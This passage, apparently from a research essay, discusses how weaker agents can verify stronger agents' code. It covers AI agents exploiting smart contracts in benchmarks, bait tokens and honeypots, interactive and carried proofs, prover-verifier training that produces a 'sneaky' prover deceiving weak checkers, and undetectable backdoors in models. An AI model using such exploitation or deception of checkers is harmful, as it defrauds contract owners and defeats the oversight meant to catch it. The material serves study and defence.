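Information about what the other side wants is harder to exploit. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told agents the other party's preferences in negotiations over several issues at once. The agents described those preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. They often offered the other side what it valued without asking for what they valued in return, and the opening offers influenced the final agreement more than either side's real priorities did.

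Newer models differ widely in what they do with such information. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) compares markets in which agents receive either rough or complete information about each other's preferences, values and costs. With complete information, GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, GPT-5.1's fell from 0.77 to 0.57, and Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17. The models' similar scores with rough information did not predict which one would cope with more. More detail also sometimes worsened outcomes when different models dealt with each other.

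A stronger party that wants a good deal for both sides may therefore do better to send the weaker party only the facts relevant to its decision. The weaker party can also ask for this, or filter what it receives before its model reads it. But if the stronger party chooses which facts to send, it can leave out the ones that would make the weaker party refuse.

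## Public contract code on blockchains and the agents that read it

In the experiments with language models, researchers decided who could read whose code, but on a blockchain everyone can read all of it. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep and check. Some, such as Ethereum, also store and run programs called smart contracts, which can hold money and pay it out according to their code. These contracts run exchanges and lending markets without anyone approving individual payments.

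Contract code is public because the computers in the network have to run it to check the results. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) explain in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that the same starting state and the same transactions always produce the same result. Anyone can therefore copy the current state to their own computer and test a transaction before submitting it.

A contract's machine instructions are always public, and its owner can choose only whether to publish the readable source code too. Everyone can also see the contract's data, even data that the code marks as private, so a secret such as a password should never be stored there. *The Art of The Scam* (Ferreira Torres, Steichen and State, 2019) describes the website Etherscan, where a contract's creator can publish its source code and confirm that it matches the stored instructions, so that readers know the published code is the code that runs.

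A contract that nobody can change is a commitment in the strict sense. But the owners of some contracts can replace the code behind a fixed address, so a user who reads such a contract learns only what it will do until the next upgrade.

Disclosure on blockchains is one-way, because a contract can check which address is calling it but does not analyse the program behind that address. Blockchains can therefore provide evidence of what happens when capable agents study a program that can't read them, but not of how two programs that can read each other would interact.

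### Reading contracts for profit

In November 2025, an attacker stole more than $120 million from Balancer, an application for trading cryptocurrencies, by exploiting a rounding error in its public code, which the attacker understood better than its developers did.

In a study Anthropic published in late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how well AI agents can exploit flaws in contract code. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten models received the source code of each contract and a private copy of the blockchain, and had an hour to write a program that took money from the copy. Each model had eight attempts, and the best one counted.

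Together, the models exploited 207 of the contracts (51 per cent) and took $550.1 million in simulated money. The models might have read about the older thefts during training, so the researchers separately examined contracts that were exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of 20 such contracts and took $3.7 million. Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of 34, worth up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, agents had succeeded on 2 per cent and taken $5,000.

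Xiao and colleagues estimate that simulated takings doubled every 1.3 months over that year. This estimate depends heavily on two contracts, which account for 92 per cent of the money. The success rate is a better measure of progress, although its latest figure combines three models.

A stronger agent can also take more money from the same flaw. In one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 looked for every place where the flaw applied.

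### What it costs to find a flaw

Xiao and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract and $1,738 per flaw found, leaving an average profit of only $109 per flaw.

GPT-5 could find a flaw in about one contract in 1,400. If flaws are equally common elsewhere, scanning a contract pays only if the attacker could take more than about $1,740 from it. The owner of a small contract is therefore protected as Bob was when he kept less in his account than a simulation cost. But this protection is shrinking. Models process text in units called tokens, and the median number of tokens that Claude models needed for a successful attack fell by about two thirds in just under six months. If the cost of a scan fell as much, the threshold would drop to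 about $600.

### Differences between readers

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports a similar jump in ability on a benchmark built from 117 flaws, most of them found by human auditors in public competitions. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent at taking money from contracts, compared with 33.3 per cent for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits contracts, criticised the benchmark, saying that at least four of the flaws EVMbench rates as severe can't be exploited in practice.

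Peng and colleagues repeated the test with more models and settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 61.1 per cent, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored at most 49.7 per cent. The researchers also tested five agents on 22 thefts that happened after the models came out. The agent that was best at detection found 65 per cent of the flaws, but no agent made a profit in any of the 110 attempts of up to six hours each. Many agents lost track of how the contracts interacted with other contracts or gave up after several failed transactions.

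Newer models have since had more success, though with more help. In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on three tasks drawn from 541 real thefts. The first task was to find the flaw, given only the contract's address. In the second, the agents knew the type of flaw and where it was, and had to take money from a copy of the contract. Their score is the average share of the original thief's profit that they recovered, over 200 contracts. The third task was to repair the flaw without breaking the contract for ordinary users. The table shows eight of the models:

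| Model | Finding the flaw | Taking the money | Repairing the flaw | Cost per theft attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% | $2.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.5% | 43.3% | 19.1% | $3.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.8% | 42.3% | 21.3% | $4.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.6% | 36.6% | 7.4% | $0.37 |
| GLM-5.1 | 16.8% | 24.9% | 3.2% | $0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.2% | 20.2% | 1.1% | $14.92 |
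| GPT-5.2 | 17.7% | 17.5% | 17.5% or 24.5% | $0.34 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6.5% | 3.6% | 1.1% | $0.11 |

The paper gives two different repair scores for GPT-5.2. The strongest model recovered about twelve times as much of the available profit as the weakest. Skill at one task does not guarantee skill at another, since Gemini 3.1 Pro found flaws almost as often as GPT-5.5 but recovered less than half as much money. Price does not reliably predict performance either, since DeepSeek V4 Pro cost one fortieth as much per attempt as Gemini and did much better.

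These scores probably overstate how well the models handle unfamiliar contracts. On thefts from 2025 or later, Opus 4.7's score fell from 36.3 to 20.9 per cent for finding the flaw and from 44.9 to 38.8 per cent for taking the money. Huang and colleagues treat these thefts as too recent to be in the models' training data. That is doubtful for some of the thefts, because according to Xiao and colleagues, the training data for the older Opus 4.5 runs to June 2025.

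Good tools can make up for some of a model's weakness. *EvoPoC* (2026) describes a system built for attacking contracts, in which every model tested succeeded in more than 78 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2, one of the weaker models in the table, took the most money in that study. The two studies used different contracts and scoring, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a contract's owner can't judge how well an attacker reads code from the model alone.

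### Mistakes and strategies

Most of the flaws in these benchmarks are programming mistakes. Huang and colleagues attribute 32 per cent of the thefts they studied to errors in a contract's arithmetic or records, 18 per cent to missing limits on who can do what, and 17 per cent to unchecked input. Another 9 per cent involve reentrancy, where an outside program calls a contract again before the contract has finished updating its records. Xiao and colleagues excluded thefts that relied on stolen keys or on tricking people.

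In most of these cases, owners lost money because the contract's code did not do what they intended. Price manipulation accounts for the remaining 23 per cent and is closer to a strategic loss. The contract follows its rule exactly, but the rule relies on a price that an attacker can briefly distort. The attacker profits because the contract's response is predictable, much as the human in Slepnev's game profits from an agent that always gives its best reply.

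The benchmarks therefore show that strong readers find mistakes that a contract's authors miss. They are much weaker evidence about whether an owner loses by publishing a contract that works exactly as the owner intends.

Data on robbed contracts can't show whether it helps to hide the source code or make it complicated. Of the 541 robbed contracts, 116 had published only machine instructions, so hiding the source did not save them, but nobody counted how many similar contracts escaped. Among 48 contracts robbed in 2025, Xiao and colleagues found almost no relationship between the complexity of the code and the amount stolen. That sample also leaves out any contracts that were too complicated to rob.

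### Contracts built as bait

Public code can also be a trap for its readers. Some of the most active traders on blockchains are bots, programs that look for profitable trades and make them automatically. In a sandwich trade, a bot sees that someone is about to buy a token and buys it first. This pushes up the price, and the bot sells right after the other purchase goes through. Fortune (2022) cites a Bloomberg report that bots on Ethereum had earned hundreds of millions of dollars this way, and possibly billions.

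In March 2021, a trader named Worsley used a token called Salmonella to trap sandwich-trading bots. The token worked normally for its owner, but other buyers received only a tenth of the amount they paid for, although the transaction record showed the full amount. Worsley then placed orders that looked like easy targets for a sandwich trade. The bots bought first and, as Worsley told CoinDesk, were left with tokens they couldn't sell. According to CoinDesk's *Bad Sandwich* (2021), a bot belonging to the mining group Ethermine spent about 130 ether, worth roughly $250,000, on Salmonella and a second token called Listeria.

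The trap was a few lines of public code that made the token work differently for its owner than for everyone else. The token did not need to detect a simulation, unlike an AI assistant that behaves well only when it recognises a test. A bot that simulated the purchase and counted the tokens it received would have detected the shortfall, but the bots seem to have assumed that the token worked like any other.

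Worsley could rely on this because the bots were predictable too. Their past trades were public, and they bought whenever a trade looked profitable enough. Within days, the bots' operators had improved their checks, and the trap earned much less.

A bot has to decide whether to pay to check a token, as Alice had to decide whether to pay for a test of the assistant. If a check costs $1 and a bait token would cost the bot $10,000, checking is worth it once more than one token in 10,000 is bait. Traps therefore work best while they are rare, especially against bots that skip checks because they have to act before a pending trade goes through.

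Other traps target people who look for flaws in contracts. A honeypot is a contract with an apparent flaw that would let anyone who pays in some money withdraw everything. A second, hidden trick traps the payment in the contract. *A Data Science Approach for Honeypot Detection in Ethereum* (2019) notes that the creators often publish the source code to make the supposed flaw easier to find.

Ferreira Torres and colleagues built a tool that searched more than two million contracts and identified 690 as honeypots. When they checked its results by hand, 87 per cent were correct. They examined 282 honeypots in detail and found 240 victims and a total profit of about $90,000, or about $320 per honeypot. Two thirds of the profit, measured in ether, came from a technique that relied on Etherscan not showing certain changes to the contract's stored data. Someone could read the source code correctly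 and still lose money, but a simulation on a full copy of the blockchain would have included those changes.

Honeypots mainly catch readers of middling ability. People who can't read code won't notice the apparent flaw, so a honeypot catches them only if it is disguised as something like a lottery. A very good reader will see both the flaw and the trap.

False records still mislead people who trust them. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* examines a sandwich trade that appeared to earn a bot nearly $1.8 million. The token took a 90 per cent fee on every trade but recorded the full amounts, and the bot earned nothing.

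### Checking the code before release

Owners can use the same models to look for flaws first, and at a much lower cost than attackers. A GPT-5 scan cost $1.22 per contract. An owner needs to scan only their own contracts, while an attacker had to scan about 1,400 to find one flaw. Owners also know what their code is supposed to do, so they could give an agent hints. Peng and colleagues cite an EVMbench experiment in which hints from a human raised an agent's score at taking money from 65.2 to 95.7 per cent.

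An attacker may need only one flaw to rob a contract, but the owner has to find them all. In tests by Peng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 found at least one flaw in 30 of 40 projects but only 57 of the 120 flaws. Six of the 22 recent thefts involved flaws that all or nearly all of the agents detected, so a scan before release would probably have caught them. No agent detected the flaws in four others. Peng and colleagues warn developers that relying on scans alone could give them a false sense of security. The benchmarks also don't penalise false alarms, which someone has to sort through.

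Repairing a flaw is a separate problem. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's changes stopped 98.9 per cent of the attacks, but only 1.1 per cent of the changes also let ordinary users carry on as before. The other repairs that stopped attacks would protect the money but make the contract useless.

Many owners can't repair a contract after release. Of the 541 robbed contracts, 388 had no way to replace their code. Unchangeable code makes a contract a credible commitment, but it also makes mistakes permanent, so auditing these contracts before release is especially important. An owner who keeps the power to upgrade can fix mistakes later, but users then have to trust that the owner won't change the terms.

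Well-meaning readers can also help protect a contract after its release. The agents found a new flaw in each of two contracts, but Xiao and colleagues could not reach the developers of either. In the first case, an anonymous volunteer recovered all the money at risk and returned it to its owners. In the second, a thief found the same flaw four days after the agents did and took about $1,000.

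## A weak checker facing a strong author

In benchmarks of contract code, weaker agents miss flaws that stronger ones find. But a weaker agent can sometimes establish something about a program without understanding it. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, so the weaker agent can let the stronger one find the answer and then check it.

### Finding and checking

Suppose a stronger party hands over a table of numbers, C, and claims it is the product of two tables, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Each of the million entries in C is a sum of 1,000 products, so the usual method takes a billion multiplications. A weaker party that repeated the whole calculation would gain nothing from the stronger party's help.

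Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published a test in 1977 that needs much less computation. The weaker party draws a list of 1,000 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It multiplies B by this list, then multiplies A by the resulting list of 1,000 numbers. It also multiplies C by the original list. Each of these three steps takes a million multiplications, so one round takes about 3 million. The two final lists always match if C is the true product, so any difference between them shows that C is wrong.

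A wrong table passes a round with probability at most one half. Suppose the entry in row 5 and column 8 of C is wrong. The eighth random bit decides whether that error affects the result for row 5. Whatever the other 999 bits are, switching the eighth one changes the gap between the two results for that row, so at most one of its two values can make them match. A wrong table therefore passes all 20 rounds with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications, which is 6 per cent of the billion needed to recompute C. For tables ten times as wide, they take 0.6 per cent.

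The weaker party doesn't learn how the stronger one found C, and doesn't need to. But it has to draw the random bits after it receives the table, from a source the stronger party can't predict, just as hidden randomness kept Bob's password safe from a strong reader. A stronger party that knew bits 8 and 9 would both be 1 could add 1 to an entry in column 8 and subtract 1 from its neighbour in column 9, and the errors would cancel.

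### Interactive proofs

In Freivalds' test, the stronger party sends one message. In an interactive proof, the weaker party can also ask questions, so it can check claims that seem uncheckable. Suppose the stronger party claims that two large networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The weaker party can't work this out itself. But it can pick one of the two by a secret coin toss, shuffle the labels and ask the stronger party which network the result came from.

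If the networks differ, a strong enough party can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled copy fits both equally well, so the stronger party can only guess and is right half the time. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is again about one in a million.

A good proof method of this kind has two properties. **Completeness** means that the checker accepts a true claim from an honest prover. **Soundness** means that no prover can get the checker to accept a false claim, except with a tiny probability. A weaker checker needs soundness because it holds no matter how capable or dishonest the prover is.

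In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if settling it would take an astronomically long time. Such claims include "this program, given this input, cooperates", if the program uses a reasonable amount of memory. So in principle, a stronger party could run a test that is too much work for the weaker party and then prove the result to it, although the proof may take the stronger party far more work than the test.

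### Code that comes with a proof

A program's author can also attach a written proof to the program. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, developed this idea, which they call proof-carrying code, for the kernel, the core of an operating system. Applications sometimes want to run their own code inside the kernel because it is faster there, but a faulty or malicious program could then damage everything on the computer. The kernel can't work out what arbitrary machine code will do, so it leaves that to the code's author:

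1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy. It contains a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement, which is true only if the program never breaks the rules. It also lists the axioms that a proof may use and the conditions that the kernel guarantees when it starts the program.
2. The author writes the program, derives the statement, proves it and attaches the proof.
3. The kernel checks that the proof is valid and belongs to this program. It then runs the program without monitoring it.

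In one example, the kernel keeps a table with two entries for each application, a tag and a piece of data. The policy lets a program read its own two entries and change the data if the tag is not zero. The program may not touch any other entries.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network messages an application wants. The kernel took between 1 and 3 milliseconds to check a proof, and only had to do so once per program. Finding the proof took about 5 to 10 seconds when the system needed no human help (Lee 1996), so the author did over a thousand times as much work as the checker. If somebody alters the program or the proof afterwards, the kernel either rejects it or runs a program that still obeys the policy, so it doesn't have to check who wrote the code.

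A weak DUPOC program could use the same method if the stronger party supplied the proof of cooperation. The proof search that Critch and colleagues published already contains a proof checker, so the program could drop the search and keep the checker. Its budget would then need to cover only reading the proof.

The author's job is harder than the checker's. Necula and Lee call automatic proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to wide use of their method. Their packet filters had no loops. For a program with loops, the author also has to supply a statement that stays true on every pass. When their system got stuck on a proof, a programmer had to add new facts about arithmetic to it.

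The author can add checks that stop the program whenever it is about to break a rule. The checks slow the program a little, but they make it easy to prove that it never breaks the rule. The same method could probably work for an agent built on a large neural network. Nobody can write a useful proof about millions of weights, but a developer could put the network inside a small program that blocks forbidden actions and prove that the small program works.

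### Training a strong model to be checkable

Most of what a language model writes has no formal proof. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a strong model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. They used grade-school mathematics problems and two models from the GPT-4 family, a large "prover" and a much smaller "verifier".

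When the prover was first trained only to get the right answer, its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

The researchers then trained the two models against each other in rounds. In each round, the verifier learned to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones. The prover then practised two roles. In the helpful role it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that did. The next round's verifier also trained on the new sneaky solutions.

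Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more reliably. The helpful prover ended up as readable as the model had been at the start, but it solved about 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only on correctness. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

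The size of the gap between the two models mattered:

| Verifier's training compute, relative to the prover's | Outcome |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Training is unstable, and the prover is weak and hard to follow |
| Between one thousandth and about one sixtieth | The method works |
| Equal | The prover is accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier does not become harder to fool |

Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would fix the failures. But they suspect that a very small verifier can't check the solutions at all, and that a prover the same size as its verifier can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. If so, a checker should not be too similar to the author it checks. Within the range that worked, bigger verifiers were harder to fool. No attack after the first round succeeded against a verifier one hundredth the prover's size, while a verifier one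 thousandth the prover's size stayed vulnerable for several rounds.

The training also produces a model that is good at deceiving weak checkers. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler with each round, and people found fewer of them, but this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, removed the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to find the right answer. A separate translator then rewrites the solution so that a weak verifier can check it, without changing the answer. If the solver's answer is wrong, the translator loses reward for making it convincing. On 1,024 test problems, the accuracies were:

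| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and they used small models released in 2023 and 2024. They note that the ordinary game may also have scored low because its prover had no room to reason before writing its solution. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the benefit of separating the solver from the translator.

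A weaker party that meets somebody else's agent has no control over how that agent was trained, and the agent may be playing the sneaky role. The weaker party could still use a verifier hardened in this way. But the verifier is only as good as the attacks it trained against, and Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only for provers of the same kind as the helpful one. They also relied on problems with known answers. A trainer can get answers about a program by running it, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did for their reading test, so it should be possible to train a small model to check a strong model's explanation of what a program will do. But running the program can't grade an explanation that claims its owner means well.

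### Stating what you want proved

A proof helps only if the weaker party can write down the property it wants. The kernel's designers could do this because they knew exactly which parts of memory a program should be allowed to access, but there is no such definition of "this program will not exploit me."

Some of the earlier harms are easy to describe, but others are not. In the prisoner's dilemma, the weaker party wants a proof that the other program cooperates with its own. In the start-up, Bob wants a proof that Alice's program never tries his password. In Slepnev's game, however, the two sides may disagree about which demand is unfair. Alice can ask for a proof that the AI assistant never sends her money to an unknown account. She can't ask for a proof that it never makes a bad trade on purpose, because a bad trade can also be an honest mistake.

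The weaker party can instead list what the program may do and forbid everything else. It might allow payments to three named accounts, fees of up to 1 per cent and trades in ten named shares. Each limit is easy to state, and the program can check it before every action. But the assistant must then pass up good trades in other shares, and finding those trades may be the reason for hiring it.

Even a valid proof can leave a gap if the policy is bad. For example, a proof that a contract follows its rules would not have stopped the thefts that relied on price manipulation. With a proof, the weaker party doesn't have to read the code, but it still needs a good policy, and the stronger party is likely to be better at finding loopholes. The weaker party should at least write the policy itself or use one that many others have tested, rather than accept the stronger party's draft.

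### Backdoors that no reader can find

Sometimes even a very capable reader can't find what a program's author has hidden. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on past customers and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor that lets it use a secret key to get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the loan amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

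Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors can exist in two forms. One works for any model and uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered model behaves exactly like the original unless the application contains a valid signature. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the two models differ, so testing won't reveal the backdoor to the bank. The proof assumes that the bank can only run the model. If the bank could read the model's code, it might notice the part that verifies signatures.

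In the other form, the company uses the training method and data that the bank prescribed and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. Even with the model's complete description, the training data and those random numbers, the bank can't tell the model from an honestly trained one in any reasonable time, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer, and leave open how far it extends to other popular training methods.

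Duclaux and colleagues showed that a weak reader can't rely on a party that can always switch to a look-alike program. A backdoor of the second form creates a look-alike for every reader, even one as capable as the company.

A proof that small changes to an application never change a model's decision would rule out a backdoor. Suppose a training method always produces models with this property, but a company can still plant undetectable backdoors in them. A fast method for finding such proofs for honest models would fail on a backdoored model and so expose it. If the backdoors are undetectable, then no such fast method exists.

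The bank can try to disarm the backdoor without finding it. To use the backdoor, the company has to get a specially altered application to the model, and the bank can make this harder by rounding all amounts to the nearest thousand. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar defence, in which the user adds random noise to each input. This defence works only if the user knows how large the company's alterations can be, and a company that knows about the noise can prepare for it. Training the model a little further doesn't reliably help either, because the signature backdoor can be built to survive that.

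A better approach is to check the training instead of the finished model. The company proves that it ran the agreed method correctly, using random numbers that the bank supplied or that several parties drew together. This takes the company considerably more work than training alone. It suits only a bank that knows which method it wants but lacks the computers to run it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder when the bank relies on the company to choose the method, and they leave that case open.

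### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

The kernel runs the program it has just checked, so nobody can swap it. Two agents that deal at a distance have no such assurance, so a party has to show that the code it has shared governs its behaviour. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) names this as an obstacle to using programs that read each other.

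The weaker party can ask to run the code on its own computer, as the kernel does, or both parties can use a host they trust. A public blockchain is one such host, but it suits small programs better than large models. A stronger party may refuse to hand over its model, because the weaker one could then run it as often as it liked.

Even an accurate copy of an agent's code doesn't show what else its owner runs. Alice could show Bob a program that never tries his bank password and use another program to try it. No proof about the first program would protect him from the second. Bob could protect himself by asking the bank to accept instructions only from the program he checked. More generally, a weaker party is safer if it controls access to what it wants to protect, because then it doesn't need to know about every agent the other side owns.

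### Disclosure in exchange for disclosure

A weaker party can also set conditions on what it reveals. DiGiovanni and Clifton study programs that reveal private information only to other programs that meet certain conditions. Their main example is a dispute between two countries.

The countries disagree about a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The second country has a 70 per cent chance of winning if its army is strong and a 30 per cent chance if it is weak, so war is worth 60 or 20 to it on average. The first country thinks there is a one in four chance that the army is strong. If it offers 60, the second country always accepts and the first keeps 40. If it offers 20, only a weak country accepts, and the first country averages 65. It therefore offers 20, and a strong country goes to war. War gives the first country an average of 20 and the second 60, although both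 would prefer a peaceful split of 30 and 70.

The strong country could prove its strength by letting inspectors in. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. In a surprise raid there, the other country would gain 10 and the strong country would lose 15. The other country won't raid without knowing the weak point, because it would lose 30 if it raided the wrong place. After an inspection, it would offer the strong country 60 and then raid the weak point, leaving the strong country with 45. The strong country does better to refuse the inspection and fight.

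Conditional disclosure avoids the war. The second country's program reads the first country's program and reveals the army's strength only if that program will offer 70 and leave the weak point alone. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and fights. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure if the others punished it without revealing their own secrets to it. In an earlier design by Peters and Szentes, programs disclose unconditionally, so a party's secrets are exposed even when it has to punish someone who refused to disclose.

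In the start-up game, this term would prevent the theft that made Bob turn the project down. He would show his code only to a program that leaves his account alone.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a version in which programs simulate each other, based on Oesterheld's program that sometimes cooperates unconditionally. If the programs disclose and cooperate unconditionally 5 per cent of the time, a cheater can gain up to about 11 per cent of the highest payoff in the game. At 1 per cent, the limit falls to 2 per cent, but the simulations take longer because they are certain to stop only after two levels in a row at which the programs act unconditionally. This takes about 420 levels on average at 5 per cent and about 10,000 at 1 per cent, and the number of runs can multiply at each level. A weaker party probably can't run that many simulations and would need a proof from the other side instead.

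An exchange of code can also be very unequal. In odds and evens, a weaker party that shows its automaton loses every round, and it may not have enough memory to use the automaton it gets in return. It should therefore decide whether to show its code based on what the other program will do, not just on whether the other side has shown its code.

Each program also has to understand the other's conditions. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing source code may be impractical and may lead to commitments that don't work together. DiGiovanni and Clifton likewise doubt that neural networks trained separately will understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

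### Proofs of named properties

A party that has to reassure the other side can offer a zero-knowledge proof of one property in place of its code. Such a proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Bob could prove that his program will choose the joint project over the guessing game without revealing his password or his number. He would avoid both the theft and Alice walking out. The same method would let a stronger party prove something about a model that it doesn't want to hand over.

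Producing the proof takes work, and for a large neural network the amount may be prohibitive. The checker also learns only about the properties it asked about. If it receives a proof of three properties, it will not notice a danger it had never thought of, as it might if it read the whole code.

A weaker party that keeps most of its code secret may look as if it has something to hide, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose ten kinds of agent, with reliabilities of 10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on up to 100 per cent, can each prove how reliable they are. If all of them stay silent, a client will expect the average, 55 per cent, so the best agents will come forward. The client then expects less of those that remain, and the best of them come forward too. This continues until only the least reliable kind has nothing to gain from coming forward, so the client can infer that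 a silent agent is of that kind.

Unravelling stops if disclosure is burdensome, if the client isn't sure the agent can prove anything, or if disclosure exposes a weakness, as it did for the strong country. A weaker party with a good reason for secrecy should therefore state that reason, and it can use a narrow proof to refute the worst suspicions easily.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies settings where the other side would use full information against the party that reveals it. For example, an employer who learned exactly how little a worker would accept would offer just that. In these settings, the party with the information can do as well by choosing what to disclose as by committing to a disclosure rule in advance. But in some equilibria it does worse than if it had no evidence to show.

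### Disclosure in stages

If one side shows its code first, the other can read it and then keep its own code secret. The two sides can limit this risk by showing a little at a time. *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010) constructs equilibria in which two players with information useful to each other disclose it gradually, with no fixed end. Each later disclosure compensates the other player for what that player has already disclosed.

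Suppose that at each stage both parties show a piece of code at the same moment. Each party loses 1 point by showing a piece and gains 3 by seeing one. A party that withholds its piece saves 1 point but ends the exchange, so it gives up a net gain of 2 points for each stage that would have followed. If there are exactly ten stages, neither party has a reason to show its last piece, so neither has a reason to show the one before it, and by the same reasoning the exchange never starts. If there is instead always a chance *p* of another stage, the expected number of further stages is *p*/(1 − *p*). Showing the code is then at least as good as withholding it if this number is at least one half, which means *p* must be at least one third.

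Under staged disclosure, a party that gets cheated loses 1 instead of what it would lose by revealing its whole program. This would have protected a weaker party that showed all its code to a stronger one and got nothing back.

If a weaker agent reveals its code in pieces, the early pieces may give away too much, just as partial knowledge of a player's automaton can help an opponent in odds and evens. The weaker agent can't easily judge what a far better reader will infer from a fragment.

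Fragments of a program are also less useful to a weak reader, because a few lines can reverse the meaning of everything before them, as they did in the Salmonella token. A weak reader that sees nine tenths of a program and finds nothing wrong has learned very little about what the program will do.

The parties can also delay binding themselves. *Boomerang*, a proposal for dissolving some commitment races, gives every commitment a waiting period. When the period ends, each party either makes its commitment binding or withdraws it, and its choice can depend on what the other parties have decided. Applied to code, a waiting period would give a slow reader time to check a program, and would let two parties with clashing demands withdraw them. But every party has to accept the delay, and an agent that has already bound itself outside the protocol gains an advantage over those that wait.

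### Only the part that governs the deal

DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that sharing code can reveal private information. They suggest building agents in modules, so that an agent can show its decision-making code and keep its private information in another module. A buyer's agent might show the rule "accept any price up to my limit" and keep the limit in a separate file. The seller learns that the agent will never refuse a low price out of spite, but has to guess the limit. This design would have prevented the overpayments by agents that revealed their budgets.

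The strategy and the information are easy to separate in an ordinary program but hard to separate in a neural network, where both may sit in the same weights. The agent's developer can create the separation by letting a network propose an action and a short program decide. The other side then has to read only the short program, which can be simple enough for a weak reader or for a proof. This makes the agent less flexible, because it can do only what the short program allows, even when its network has found something better for both sides.

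DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest a secure box for agents that can't divide their code. Each agent puts a copy of itself in the box, where the copies can read each other completely but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what the agents' disclosure rules allow, and if one tries to send anything else, the box deletes its contents. Both agents have to trust the box, but they don't need a third party to judge the deal.

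The box also puts a weak agent's copy in direct contact with a much more capable copy. If both are language models, the stronger copy may be able to persuade the weaker one to send out a false report, so the weak agent should accept only a yes or a no from its copy.
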